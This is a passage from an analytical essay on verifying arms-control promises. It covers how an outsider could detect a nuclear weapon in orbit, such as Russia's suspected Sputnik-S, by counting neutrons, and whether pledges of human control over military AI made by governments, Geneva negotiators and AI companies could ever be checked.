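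The lack of any known false alarm is also significant, because survey ships that find unfamiliar structures should sometimes raise suspicions that turn out to be wrong. Even one such case, taken through consultation to an agreed inspection, would have shown whether owners cooperate. The parties could instead have run a test by placing harmless objects on the seabed and asking other navies to find and identify them.

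## A ban without a checking procedure: nuclear weapons in orbit

The Seabed Treaty gives a party that suspects a hidden launcher a procedure to follow, though most of it is untried. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons from orbit but gives parties neither a right nor a procedure to check whether another's satellite carries one. The United States has accused Russia since 2024 of developing such a weapon, and physicists have begun to work out how an outsider could check a satellite for one.

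### Visits on the Moon but not in orbit

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty, in the text published by the U.S. Department of State, opens all "stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles" on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of the other parties. Unlike observers in Antarctica, visitors must give reasonable advance notice, so that the two sides can consult and take safety precautions. The right applies "on a basis of reciprocity", which presumably means that a government that keeps others out of its lunar base can expect to be kept out of theirs.

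Article XII contains the treaty's only right of access, and it allows visits to spacecraft on the Moon but not in orbit. It therefore covers places where there is still almost nothing to visit and leaves out satellites, which are the most likely carriers of a nuclear weapon in space.

*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026), citing an earlier study, gives two reasons why the treaty has no procedure for checking its ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Nobody in the 1960s saw a way to inspect satellites in space, and inspecting them on the ground would have risked exposing the secrets of reconnaissance satellites.

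Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty provides for consultation about interference, not suspected breaches. Suppose Finland believes that a Russian satellite carries a warhead. It may request consultation if it has reason to think the activity would cause "potentially harmful interference" with peaceful activities in space. A warhead would cause such interference if it exploded, but not while it stayed in its orbit. Russia could reply that the satellite is a radar and that there is nothing to discuss. Unlike the seabed procedure, Article IX provides no further step after the request.

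Two other articles help a little. Under Article X, parties must consider requests to observe the flight of their space objects, on terms the governments concerned agree. Article XI commits them to tell the UN Secretary-General and the public about the nature, conduct, locations and results of their activities, but only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable".

The Registration Convention, a separate agreement that took effect in 1976, made part of this duty more specific. The Soviet Union ratified it in 1978. A state must send the Secretary-General five facts about each object it registers: the launching state, a designation or registration number, the date and place of launch, the basic orbit, and the object's "general function". This declaration lets other governments match an object on their radar to an owner and a stated purpose, but nobody verifies the purpose, and a state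 can describe the general function as vaguely as "defence tasks".

The information can also arrive late. The United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects Launched* (2025) contains a Russian note on space launches dated 31 January 2025, which the UN Secretariat distributed ten months later, on 4 December. With such a delay, a nuclear weapon could be in orbit for most of a year before other governments read its owner's description of it.

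### From Kosmos 2553 to Sputnik-S

Governments know roughly what a nuclear explosion in space does because they have set some off. In July 1962 the United States detonated a 1.4-megaton device 400 kilometres up in a test called Starfish Prime. The Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the blast, and damage occurred to at least eight of the 24 satellites that were in orbit or were launched in the following weeks. About 15,800 satellites work in orbit today, according to *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?* (Cotterell, 2026). Huber reports that one explosion would immediately reach about a fifth of the low-orbit region and could keep damaging satellites for months or years, although the later effects are hard to predict.

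Such a weapon may also be more attractive than it was in 1967. A constellation of thousands of satellites keeps working when it loses a few, so a missile that destroys one achieves little, but a nuclear explosion could disable many at once.

Russia launched Kosmos 2553, the satellite at the centre of the dispute, in February 2022, shortly before invading Ukraine. The satellite entered an orbit about 2,000 kilometres up, in a high-radiation zone that communications and observation satellites usually avoid. Russia describes it as part of a radar system called Neitron, used for surveillance and remote sensing.

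In 2024, American officials said publicly that Russia was working on a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, and that Kosmos 2553 might be testing parts for it. Russia denied this. That April, the United States and Japan proposed a UN Security Council resolution to reaffirm the ban in Article IV. Russia vetoed it and China abstained.

Russia backed a rival draft against weapons in space, which failed on 20 May. *Russia's Hypocrisy and Double Standards on Nuclear Weapons in Space*, an article in the American military publication Diálogo Américas, reports that some Council members called the draft a distraction. It may have been one, but the two drafts also differed over how much to ban, as the superpowers had in 1969 over the seabed. The votes are poor evidence of what Kosmos 2553 carries.

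The satellite seems to have failed. NV's *Secret Russian satellite for nuclear arms likely defunct* (2025), which cites Reuters, reports that the tracking company LeoLabs saw it tumbling repeatedly during 2024 and had "high confidence" in that finding by December. Ground radar could thus show that the satellite was out of control, but not whether it carried uranium.

The accusations became more specific in 2026. In June, Major General Michael Traut, the head of Germany's Space Command, spoke only of a "suspicion" that Russia might be working on the technology, according to Cook (2026) in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*. In September, after the United States acknowledged that it had weapons in orbit, Russia's foreign ministry said the admission ignored the possible consequences of a conflict and threatened long-term stability in space, according to The Straits Times'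 *Russia says US acknowledgement of orbital arms ignores space conflict consequences* (2026). In October, the US Defense Intelligence Agency repeated its assessment that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon.

On 23 November the German broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that Western intelligence agencies expected Russia to launch a satellite, Sputnik-S, as early as December. According to their account, summarised in The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Dismisses Reports About Alleged Nuclear-Armed Satellite Launch* (2026), Russia assembled the satellite several years ago and stored it near Moscow, and warnings issued in November suggested that it could be in orbit within 60 days. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026) adds that analysts believe Sputnik-S is the operational version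 of Kosmos 2553, which was meant to test the effects of radiation.

The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, replied that the report contained so many "alleged" and "possible" claims that it was hardly worth taking seriously. Russia's embassy in Berlin called it part of a "propaganda campaign" and insisted that Russia strictly observes the Outer Space Treaty. As of 1 December, neither a decision to launch nor a date had been confirmed, according to the Ukrainian agency UNN's *Россия может вывести ядерное оружие в космос уже до конца года* (2026). The public cannot examine the intelligence behind the accusation and has only Russia's word for the denial. Even if Russia wanted to prove its innocence, the treaty gives it no procedure for doing so.

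A few days later, it emerged that Russia had told the United Nations it would no longer report its defence ministry's satellites. Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist who tracks orbiting objects, drew attention to the notice and called it a violation of the Registration Convention. Gohd (2026), in *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*, quotes the reaction: "This is a very clear statement that they don't want to play anymore."

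Russia based the change on a July 2025 law. TASS's *Private space operators obliged to report launches to Roscosmos* described the law at the time as requiring private companies to inform the state space corporation, with an exemption for the defence ministry's spacecraft. Russia then extended the exemption to its reports to the United Nations, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Ends 60-Year Practice of Reporting Military Satellites to UN* (2026). McDowell's objection looks sound, because the convention has no exception for military satellites and a state cannot normally use its own legislation to excuse a breach of a treaty.

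The dates make it unlikely that Russia adopted the policy to hide one particular launch. According to a Taiwanese news report, *俄羅斯終止向聯合國通報軍用衛星 撕毀半世紀太空公約* (林, 2026), the first satellite Russia left out was Kosmos-2600, launched on 5 February 2026, and the filings that announced the policy date from late August. Both the launch and the filings came well before the German reports.

Other countries can still track unregistered satellites by radar and telescope. They lose the official name and stated function, which were never strong evidence. But a state that doesn't register its satellites avoids the risk of being caught in a false statement, such as registering a warhead as a radar satellite.

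### Counting neutrons from four kilometres away

Areg Danagoulian, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has proposed a way to test a satellite like Kosmos 2553 without touching it. The method looks for a small number of neutrons as the *signature*, or measurable trace, of a prohibited object. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons* (Danagoulian, 2025) tests the idea by simulation for an orbit near 2,000 kilometres.

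That orbit passes through the inner Van Allen belt, where the Earth's magnetic field traps fast protons and electrons. Cosmic rays keep the belt supplied by striking the upper atmosphere and releasing neutrons, a few of which decay into protons and electrons on their way out. The most energetic protons are densest between about 1,800 and 3,700 kilometres above the magnetic equator.

When one of these protons hits a heavy atomic nucleus, it can knock neutrons loose, a process called spallation. A thermonuclear weapon has a heavy uranium case, and Danagoulian uses an established rule for how many neutrons a thick block of uranium releases. The rule gives 50 × (E − 0.12) neutrons per proton, where E is the proton's energy in billions of electronvolts. A proton with 1 billion electronvolts releases about 44 neutrons, and one with 0.2 billion, the lowest energy the rule covers, releases four.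 An ordinary satellite consists mostly of aluminium and light, hydrogen-rich materials, which release hardly any.

Because the belt supplies the radiation, the inspecting satellite only has to count the neutrons that come out of the object. The proposed detector is 30 centimetres square and has two layers of plastic blocks, 10 centimetres apart, that give off light when a neutron hits them. Protons and electrons from the belt would also set off the blocks, so thin plates of diamond cover each block above and below. When a charged particle triggers the diamond, the electronics discard the event. Most neutrons pass through the diamond without triggering it.

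Neutrons also rise from the Earth's atmosphere. To exclude them, the detector accepts only neutrons that hit both layers and uses the two hits to estimate the direction each came from. The inspecting satellite flies beneath the suspect satellite, so neutrons from a warhead arrive from above and those from the atmosphere arrive from below.

The expected number of counted neutrons, c, is

c = (Y/6) × t × 0.3²/(4πd²) × ε × p

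Y is the number of neutrons the warhead emits in about six hours, or three orbits, which Danagoulian puts at 9.1 × 10¹⁰. Here t is the observation time in hours, and d is the distance, 4,000 metres. The detector registers a fraction ε = 0.0054 of the neutrons that reach it, and it can register them only a fraction p = 0.77 of the time, because each charged particle briefly disables part of it.

The warhead emits about 15 billion neutrons an hour. At 4 kilometres they have spread over a sphere of about 201 million square metres, and the detector covers 0.09 square metres, so about 6.8 neutrons an hour reach it. Multiplying by 0.0054 and 0.77 gives 0.028 counts an hour, or one every 35 hours. The inspector has to wait 177 hours, or about 7.4 days, to expect five counts. Danagoulian gives 7.2 days, presumably because the published inputs are rounded.

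The target is an average of five neutrons because neutrons arrive at random, and with that average the chance of counting none is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. If a single neutron counts as a detection, a week's observation would therefore detect the warhead with a probability of more than 99%.

### What could go wrong with the measurement

One neutron is weak evidence for accusing a nuclear power. In the simulation, none of 1.68 billion background neutrons passed the direction test, from which Danagoulian calculates that the chance of a false alarm in a week's observation is below 1.1%. That is reassuring for one suspect satellite, but inspectors who examined a hundred innocent ones might still get a false alarm. They could require two counts instead. Assuming the same average counts, the chance of detection would fall only to about 96%, and the chance of two stray neutrons in the same week would be below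 0.01%.

A neutron signal also would not prove that the object was a weapon. Lead and tungsten produce spallation neutrons too, and so would the uranium in a nuclear reactor, which Article IV does not ban. Danagoulian compares a weapon with conventional satellites, so distinguishing it from a reactor in the same orbit would require a further test, such as measuring the energies of the object's gamma rays.

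The owner could try to hide the signal by wrapping the warhead in polyethylene, a plastic that slows neutrons until the detector no longer registers them. Danagoulian calculated how large the detector would have to be to find the shielded warhead within a week from 4 kilometres away.

| Thickness of polyethylene | Share of the signal that remains | Detector size needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.3 × 0.3 m |
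| 5 cm | 30% | 0.6 × 0.5 m |
| 10 cm | 12% | 0.9 × 0.9 m |
| 20 cm | 3.4% | 1.6 × 1.7 m |

Twenty centimetres of plastic would make a cheap inspector a fairly large satellite. The plastic would also trap the roughly 10 watts of heat that a warhead produces from radioactive decay. Heat is harder to get rid of in a vacuum, so years inside the plastic might make the weapon less reliable. Danagoulian leaves this question to later research, along with the exact composition of Russian warheads, which is secret.

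Distance matters more than shielding because the signal falls with the square of the distance. At 1 kilometre, the detector would receive 16 times as many neutrons as at 4. Ten detectors at 1 kilometre could finish in about an hour, during a single flyby. The 4-kilometre distance is a political choice. Danagoulian lists earlier close approaches that caused no serious crisis, including a Russian satellite that passed within 4 kilometres of an Intelsat communications satellite in 2022, and American satellites that came within 10 kilometres of five Russian ones between 2016 and 2018.

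Those precedents may not reassure a government that finds a foreign satellite circling one of its own for a week. In the autumn of 2026, American officials called a Russian approach to a Finnish-operated imaging satellite "deliberately reckless", according to Eckel's *US Accuses Russia Of 'Deliberately Reckless' Move With Military Satellite Flyby*. Russia could say the same of an inspection satellite, since it would be hard to tell from a distance whether the satellite carried a detector or a weapon.

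The estimate of a week may also be too short for a single inspector. The formula counts every neutron the warhead emits, as if the detector were always 4 kilometres away and correctly placed. In the orbit Danagoulian models, the inspector is directly beneath the suspect only once per revolution and is above it half a revolution later. A second inspector, or one that followed the suspect in the same orbit, could cover the gap.

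Even a dead satellite would emit these neutrons if it contained enough uranium, so inspectors could in principle still examine Kosmos 2553. Russia would struggle to explain a positive result, but a negative one would not clear it of the American charge, because a satellite can test a weapon's electronics without carrying any uranium.

### Searching a whole constellation

Danagoulian's method requires a satellite that is already under suspicion and in an unusual orbit. Patrick Huber, a physicist at Virginia Tech, considers a harder case, in which a state hides a warhead in one satellite among thousands. Most satellites fly where energetic protons are much scarcer, so inspectors have to irradiate the satellite themselves, which is called active interrogation.

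Huber's inspector would fire a narrow beam of high-energy photons at the satellite. The photons would split nuclei in any uranium or plutonium on board, which would then emit neutrons. The conventional explosive around a warhead's core slows many of these neutrons, while an empty satellite produces almost no slow neutrons. The detector could therefore pick up signs of a weapon's structure as well as heavy metal.

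Huber tested the idea in a simulation of Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, which had 7,852 satellites in steady operation in March 2026. Inspecting all of them within five years, with a 90% chance of finding a single warhead, would take 69 inspector spacecraft that fly alongside their targets. Four platforms that fly past without manoeuvring, supported by 16 inspectors, could achieve the same result.

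Checking a random tenth of the constellation would take only 17 inspectors, but it would be much less likely to expose a violation. A given warhead would have a 10% chance of being in the sample and, if sampled, a 90% chance of being found, or 9% overall. If a state hid five, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38%, close to the 37% that Huber reports. A state that wanted to cheat might accept those odds, though the risk of discovery would grow if the inspectors drew a new sample each period.

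The technical obstacle is that the beam requires a compact laser-driven accelerator that fires at least a thousand times a second, and nobody has yet qualified such a laser for space. The political obstacle is larger, because an owner would have to let a foreign machine approach and irradiate its satellites. In the 1980s, American researchers studied a particle beam that was meant to tell warheads from decoys but could also have disabled them. Huber keeps the dose below 1% of what a satellite absorbs naturally in five years and assumes that the parties have negotiated an agreement, without which the first shot could look like an attack.

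The choice to search Starlink, an American internet service, for Russian warheads reflects how China and Russia view the service. Chinese analysts regard it as a military system, and Russia has told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that "quasi-civilian infrastructure" may become a legitimate target. Huber concludes that neither country would trust a scheme that inspected only a few designated satellites. An American proposal to examine Kosmos 2553 would probably prompt a demand that Starlink be examined next.

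### Layers of evidence instead of a new treaty

In May 2026 three research organisations (the Council on Strategic Risks, the Secure World Foundation and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy) brought together officials and independent experts in Geneva to discuss how to verify the ban. Their joint summary, *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026), quotes a participant who called the Outer Space Treaty "an arms control treaty without a verification regime".

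The participants considered three legal routes. Governments could negotiate a formal verification protocol, which few participants thought feasible, or agree on common interpretations of the existing text. They could also build up customary law, so that states gradually come to expect each other to make declarations, allow inspections and follow rules for close approaches. The participants found this third route the most promising. Most thought reopening the treaty was politically unrealistic.

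The participants also doubted that one technical method would be enough. Only a few countries can track satellites well. Inspectors could examine the payload at the launch site if the owner let them in, and neutron and gamma-ray detectors could check it in orbit. A satellite that entered a high-radiation orbit, had no declared function and emitted neutrons would be much more suspicious than one with only one of these features. The participants favoured pooling national and commercial tracking data through the United Nations or a new body.

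Pre-launch inspection would avoid the problems of distance and close approach, but it revives the 1960s objection that an inspector looking for a warhead might also see a spy satellite's camera. A radiation detector outside a closed container could reduce that risk, because it does not have to produce a picture.

The participants thought transparency measures, including fuller registration, were the easiest place to start. Governments had already endorsed such measures, sometimes by consensus, but had not carried them out. Two months after the summary appeared, Russia announced in its filings that it would register less. This does not refute the layered approach, which is meant to survive the loss of one source, but it shows that even the easiest layer depends on the cooperation of the state under suspicion.

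A further joint report from the three organisations, published on 23 November 2026, calls verification "feasible" but challenging, according to Cotterell's summary. It suggests that countries test detection methods together, invite inspections before launch and agree in advance how to handle disputed evidence. Joint tests would help because, as the Geneva participants had warned, rivals would dismiss an American-led finding as rigged. Danagoulian's study received funding from the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear warheads. The funding doesn't change the physics, but Russia would be more likely to accept a result from a detector that neutral countries had built or tested.

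### After a detection

These proposals are possible because Article IV bans a physical object. Uranium emits neutrons under proton bombardment whatever its owner intends, so scientists could propose a test nearly sixty years later without changing the treaty. Counting neutrons would do little to enforce a rule that satellites must be "peaceful".

Even if an inspector detected neutrons from Sputnik-S, other governments would have no agreed way to remove the satellite. Under Article VIII, the state that registered a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it in space, so other states may not simply seize it. Russia could block action in the Security Council, as it did in 2024. The accusers could publish their data and impose sanctions, but the warhead would remain in orbit.

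Many participants in Geneva argued that verification would be most useful as a deterrent, because a state that expects discovery may decide not to launch. They cited the American Vela satellites, which monitored space for nuclear explosions after the 1963 test ban. Such deterrence works best against a government that wants to keep its weapon secret. A government that put a warhead in orbit to frighten its rivals would want them to know about it, and a reliable detector would only confirm the threat.

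For that case, proposals that make the weapon less effective are more useful. The Geneva summary suggests shielding satellites better against radiation, spreading their work across more satellites and preparing to replace losses quickly. Commercial operators may resist paying for the shielding, and the participants disagreed about how much it would cost.

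## What has been promised about military AI, and which promises could be checked

Most promises about military AI concern who makes a decision, which leaves no physical trace, whereas neutrons could reveal a nuclear warhead in orbit. Heads of government, diplomats in Geneva and the companies that build the models have all made such promises, often in wording that would be hard to enforce.

### What governments have agreed

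The most recent promise comes from the leaders of the two leading AI powers, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who met in Shenzhen in November 2026. On 20 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying, "Humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". SI stands for "super intelligence", which the two leaders had agreed to use instead of "artificial intelligence" at a meeting in September, according to the White House account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

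These operative words are Bessent's summary, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The summary is also ambiguous. Its first half covers "any" military decision and its second half only "major" actions. A drone that finds and destroys a single supply truck without human approval would break the first half but probably not the second, since destroying one truck is hardly a major action. "Involved" is also a weak word, because an officer who switched the drone on that morning was involved. And if SI means only the most advanced systems, a drone with simple image recognition may not be covered.

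An earlier pledge, made in Lima in November 2024, is narrower and clearer. President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House account. The pledge leaves both countries free to use AI elsewhere in their nuclear command systems, for instance to detect incoming missiles. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI-generated alarm would still make the decision, but would base it on what the software had reported. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), warned in October 2026 that "the margin for human judgment is increasingly narrow", including in nuclear matters.

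Geiss was announcing a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers. According to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), he was vague about what the forum would do. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France fund the UNIDIR centre that hosts it. Their funding is a sign of interest, but not a promise about their weapons.

The most detailed wording comes from talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 its expert group adopted "elements" for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The group described such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing death "without intervention by a human being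 operating the system". It also called for "control and human judgment" so that armed forces comply with the law of armed conflict.

On 21 November the convention's parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and that the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. The Geneva text is therefore best read as a draft promise. Türkiye said at a September meeting that the text creates no new legal obligations, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript.

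### What the companies promised, and how it changed

AI companies have set limits of their own, and several have loosened them. Google's 2018 AI Principles ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury". Google deleted that pledge in February 2025 and now promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company replaced the ban with a narrower rule against using its services to harm people or develop weapons. In summer 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

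Anthropic's contract led to an open dispute when the company refused to let its Claude models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied publicly on 26 February 2026 that current models were too unreliable for weapons that no human supervises. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

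OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The contract language it published bars the department from letting the system independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. To spot a breach, an outsider would first have to know what those rules require. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve each strike. OpenAI also said it would supply the system only through the cloud, which makes it harder to install on a drone.

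That last condition may matter more than the contract language. A company that runs a model on servers it controls can see some of what the customer asks the model to do, if the customer's secrecy rules allow. A company that hands over the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, can no longer see this. An AI supplier can therefore act as a resident observer inside an army's systems, which none of the three Cold War treaties had. But the army pays the supplier and can replace it, as happened with Anthropic.

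American companies made further promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) describes the accord's internal safety controls, oversight team and external audits, which are aimed at dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The accord does not restrict autonomous weapons or legally bind its signatories. The industry guidelines that UNIDIR is drafting will also be voluntary.

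### What a breach would look like

The table sorts these promises by whether they cover a place, an object, a purpose or an act, the same categories that separate the clauses of the older treaties. One promise in the table, to keep AI out of nuclear command altogether, is stricter than the pledge Biden and Xi made.

| Promise | Scope | What an observer would have to see to detect a breach |
|---|---|---|
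| No AI in nuclear command systems | Place | The software on every computer in the warning and launch network |
| No fully autonomous weapons (Anthropic's limit) | Object | The weapon's software and controls, or a trial in which it attacks unaided |
| No technology made mainly to injure people (Google, 2018 to 2025) | Object, defined by its purpose | Product designs and contracts |
| No military use (OpenAI, until 2024) | Purpose | Who the customers are and what they ask the model to do |
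| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (Biden and Xi) | Act | How a launch order came about |
| Humans involved in military decisions (Trump and Xi, as Bessent described it) | Act | The decision behind each operation |

Satellites could supply almost none of this evidence. For the two nuclear promises, it is inside closely guarded launch systems. A government could break the Biden–Xi pledge by installing software able to order a launch, and other governments might not find out until the software ordered one.

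OpenAI's old rule was the easiest to check, at least in part. Armies publish many of their contracts, so a journalist could have discovered a direct sale. The journalist would have had more trouble finding a sale made through another firm, and could not have detected soldiers using ordinary accounts. A breach of Google's old rule would have been harder to establish, because the company and its critics could read the same contract and disagree about the product's principal purpose. For example, software that identifies vehicles in drone footage can help a crew avoid a school bus or hit a truck.

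### One model, four jobs

An army might run a single general-purpose model on the servers at its headquarters. Interpreters could use it to translate captured letters, supply officers to plan fuel deliveries, intelligence staff to summarise the day's reports, and a targeting team to list sites to strike. All four groups would use the same weights on the same chips and send their requests as text. The actor, design, use and effect tests from the Antarctic disputes divide these jobs quite differently.

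The actor test prohibits all four activities because soldiers do them all. A promise based on it would stop the army from using AI to translate a letter in which a village mayor asks when the road will reopen. It would also permit the target list if the army hired a civilian company to produce it.

All four pass the design test, because the developer built the model to handle all kinds of text. The test is useful only for software the army has added. If engineers have connected the model to a map of enemy positions and a menu that pairs each target with a weapon, that software has no civilian use, and an inspector with access could recognise it. But an officer can get much the same list of targets and weapons by typing a request into an ordinary chat window.

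Judging AI by its use comes closest to what most people mean by a limit on military AI, but intelligence summaries are hard to classify this way. If a military promises that AI will not choose targets, it can still use AI for translation and fuel planning, but not to draw up a target list. An AI-written summary might report that a general's staff has moved into a particular farmhouse and that their cars leave at six each morning. The summary does not recommend a strike, but a targeting officer would hardly need a recommendation. Whether the summary counts as choosing a target depends on what its readers do next, which the model's records will not show.

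The effect test could reverse the usual order of concern. An army short of fuel might gain more from better delivery plans than from a longer list of targets it cannot reach. A translated radio message could reveal a headquarters that no other source had found. The army's opponents would have to guess at these advantages from outside.

A fifth approach, based on the Geneva text, is to judge the whole system by what it can do. The chair of the expert group told delegates in September that the definition does not depend on a system's intended purpose or primary function, and that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing". The headquarters model alone falls outside the definition because it cannot fire anything, but if engineers let its target list pass straight to armed drones, the combined system is covered. On a literal reading, this is true even if officers normally check the list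 first, as long as the drones could attack without them.

This solves the problem of intent but makes it hard to say where the weapon ends. Earlier drafts, including the expert group's working document, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used the phrase "functionally integrated combination". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari explains that this wording covered only components a weapon needed to work. A military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the data. The final text requires only that the components be "operating together". Sari argues that in a network where the sensors and programs supplying a target change from hour to hour, it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination is the weapon. Tools that merely could feed into an attack,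 such as the translation software of the army in the example, might count as part of a weapon and might then need the legal review that many states must carry out for new weapons.

The chair defended the new phrase as conveying the same meaning in words that all delegations would interpret the same way. Sari's doubt seems justified, because if a definition covers everything connected to a weapon, an inspector has too much to examine and the owner has good reason to refuse.

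### Whether anyone can verify human control

The main objection to any promise of human control is that it describes a process inside the attacker's command system, which need not alter the weapon or the explosion. Suppose two identical drones leave the same launcher and destroy two identical radar trucks. In one strike a lieutenant studies the picture and presses a key, and in the other the software releases the weapon by itself. A satellite operator or a survivor on the ground would see the same thing both times.

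The Geneva delegations could not agree on what the process should contain. In September 2025 Pakistan distinguished human judgement from human control, as the Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 reports in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). In Pakistan's account, *human judgement* means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. *Human control* is the power to act on that judgement by starting or stopping an attack or changing its target. An inspector can test for control by pressing the stop button, but cannot directly observe judgement because it happens in a person's head.

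Portugal and Pakistan wanted the text to call for "human judgement and control" because they feared that the order in the adopted version, "control and human judgment", would let a machine supply the control. Türkiye said it understands the phrase not to require constant direct control over a weapon in every phase of its use. Russia went further and told a preparatory meeting for the November conference that the "specific forms and methods" of control should be left to each state, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Under Russia's reading, it would be almost impossible to show that a state was in breach, since each government would define its own compliance.

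Supporters of a human control rule can reply that the decision process does leave evidence, but that it would have to come from records, the system's design and tests rather than from satellites.

*Records* can show that somebody logged in as a particular officer approved a particular target at 14:07, eleven minutes before the missile was launched. They can also show that an officer approved 100 targets in an hour, an average of 36 seconds each, which is probably too little for a serious assessment of civilian harm. But a long pause does not prove careful thought. An officer who approved all 500 proposals in a month may not have checked them properly, or the software may have made good proposals. The state that keeps the log can also falsify it or leave strikes out.

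Omissions are the easier of the two to catch, because the country under attack has its own record of roughly when and where strikes landed. If investigators later counted 40 strikes by a certain type of drone and the attacker could produce only 38 approvals, two strikes would need explaining. Enemies will not share these records during a war, so this check would mostly be useful in inquiries afterwards.

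A system's design can show whether it is able to attack without a person. An inspector can trace a launcher's wiring to confirm that it fires only when someone turns a key and that no electrical path runs from the computer to the trigger. A confirmation box on a screen is much weaker evidence because a software update could quickly remove it. Even with either safeguard, a drone that needs a person to launch it may still choose its own target an hour later, so the inspector would also have to examine its guidance software.

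*Testing* shows how a system behaves, including when something goes wrong. Testers can cut a drone's radio link in flight and see whether it holds its fire. They can also test people by adding an ambulance to a list of proposed targets and seeing whether the officer on duty rejects it. Testing people comes closer to measuring judgement than any other available method, although officers who know they are being tested will presumably take more care than they would months into a war.

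Testing can easily miss rare faults. Suppose a drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking without approval on each flight. The chance that the fault never appears in 300 test flights is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. Testers would need roughly 3,000 flights without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, and they would have to start again after a major software update. Türkiye's delegation reasonably said that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, only for predictable weapons.

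The September text gives less support to these kinds of evidence than its drafts did. In June, the draft still required states to be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how their weapons work. Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as traceability were unclear. The next day, a University of Nottingham representative offered definitions, including one of traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and actions. Italy called traceability and explainability important safeguards against unintended attacks. The September text dropped the terms anyway, along with the references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which names Russia and the United States among those responsible for weakening the text.

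The negotiators kept a more general requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This is sensible, but a state can claim to understand its weapons without producing any logs. Türkiye also stated that nothing in the report should oblige anyone to share source code or training data.

### A total ban, narrow bans or rules of conduct

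A ban on all military AI would settle the argument over the headquarters model, because all four of its uses would violate the ban. OpenAI's old policy was a ban of this kind for a single company. A ban between governments looks hopeless, because armies already depend on AI for office work and a soldier could break the rule indoors with only a laptop.

Most campaigners ask for something less sweeping, a ban on weapons that kill without human control. About 30 governments, including Pakistan, had called for one by 2020. Such a ban is attractive because a weapon that nobody may own is easier to stigmatise than one that people may own but must use carefully. Some existing defences make even this ban difficult. Guns that protect warships from missiles can fire without waiting for an operator, who would respond too late, and navies are unlikely to give them up.

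The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues for narrower bans on top of existing law. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It would also restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but they may have got off by the time the weapon arrives.

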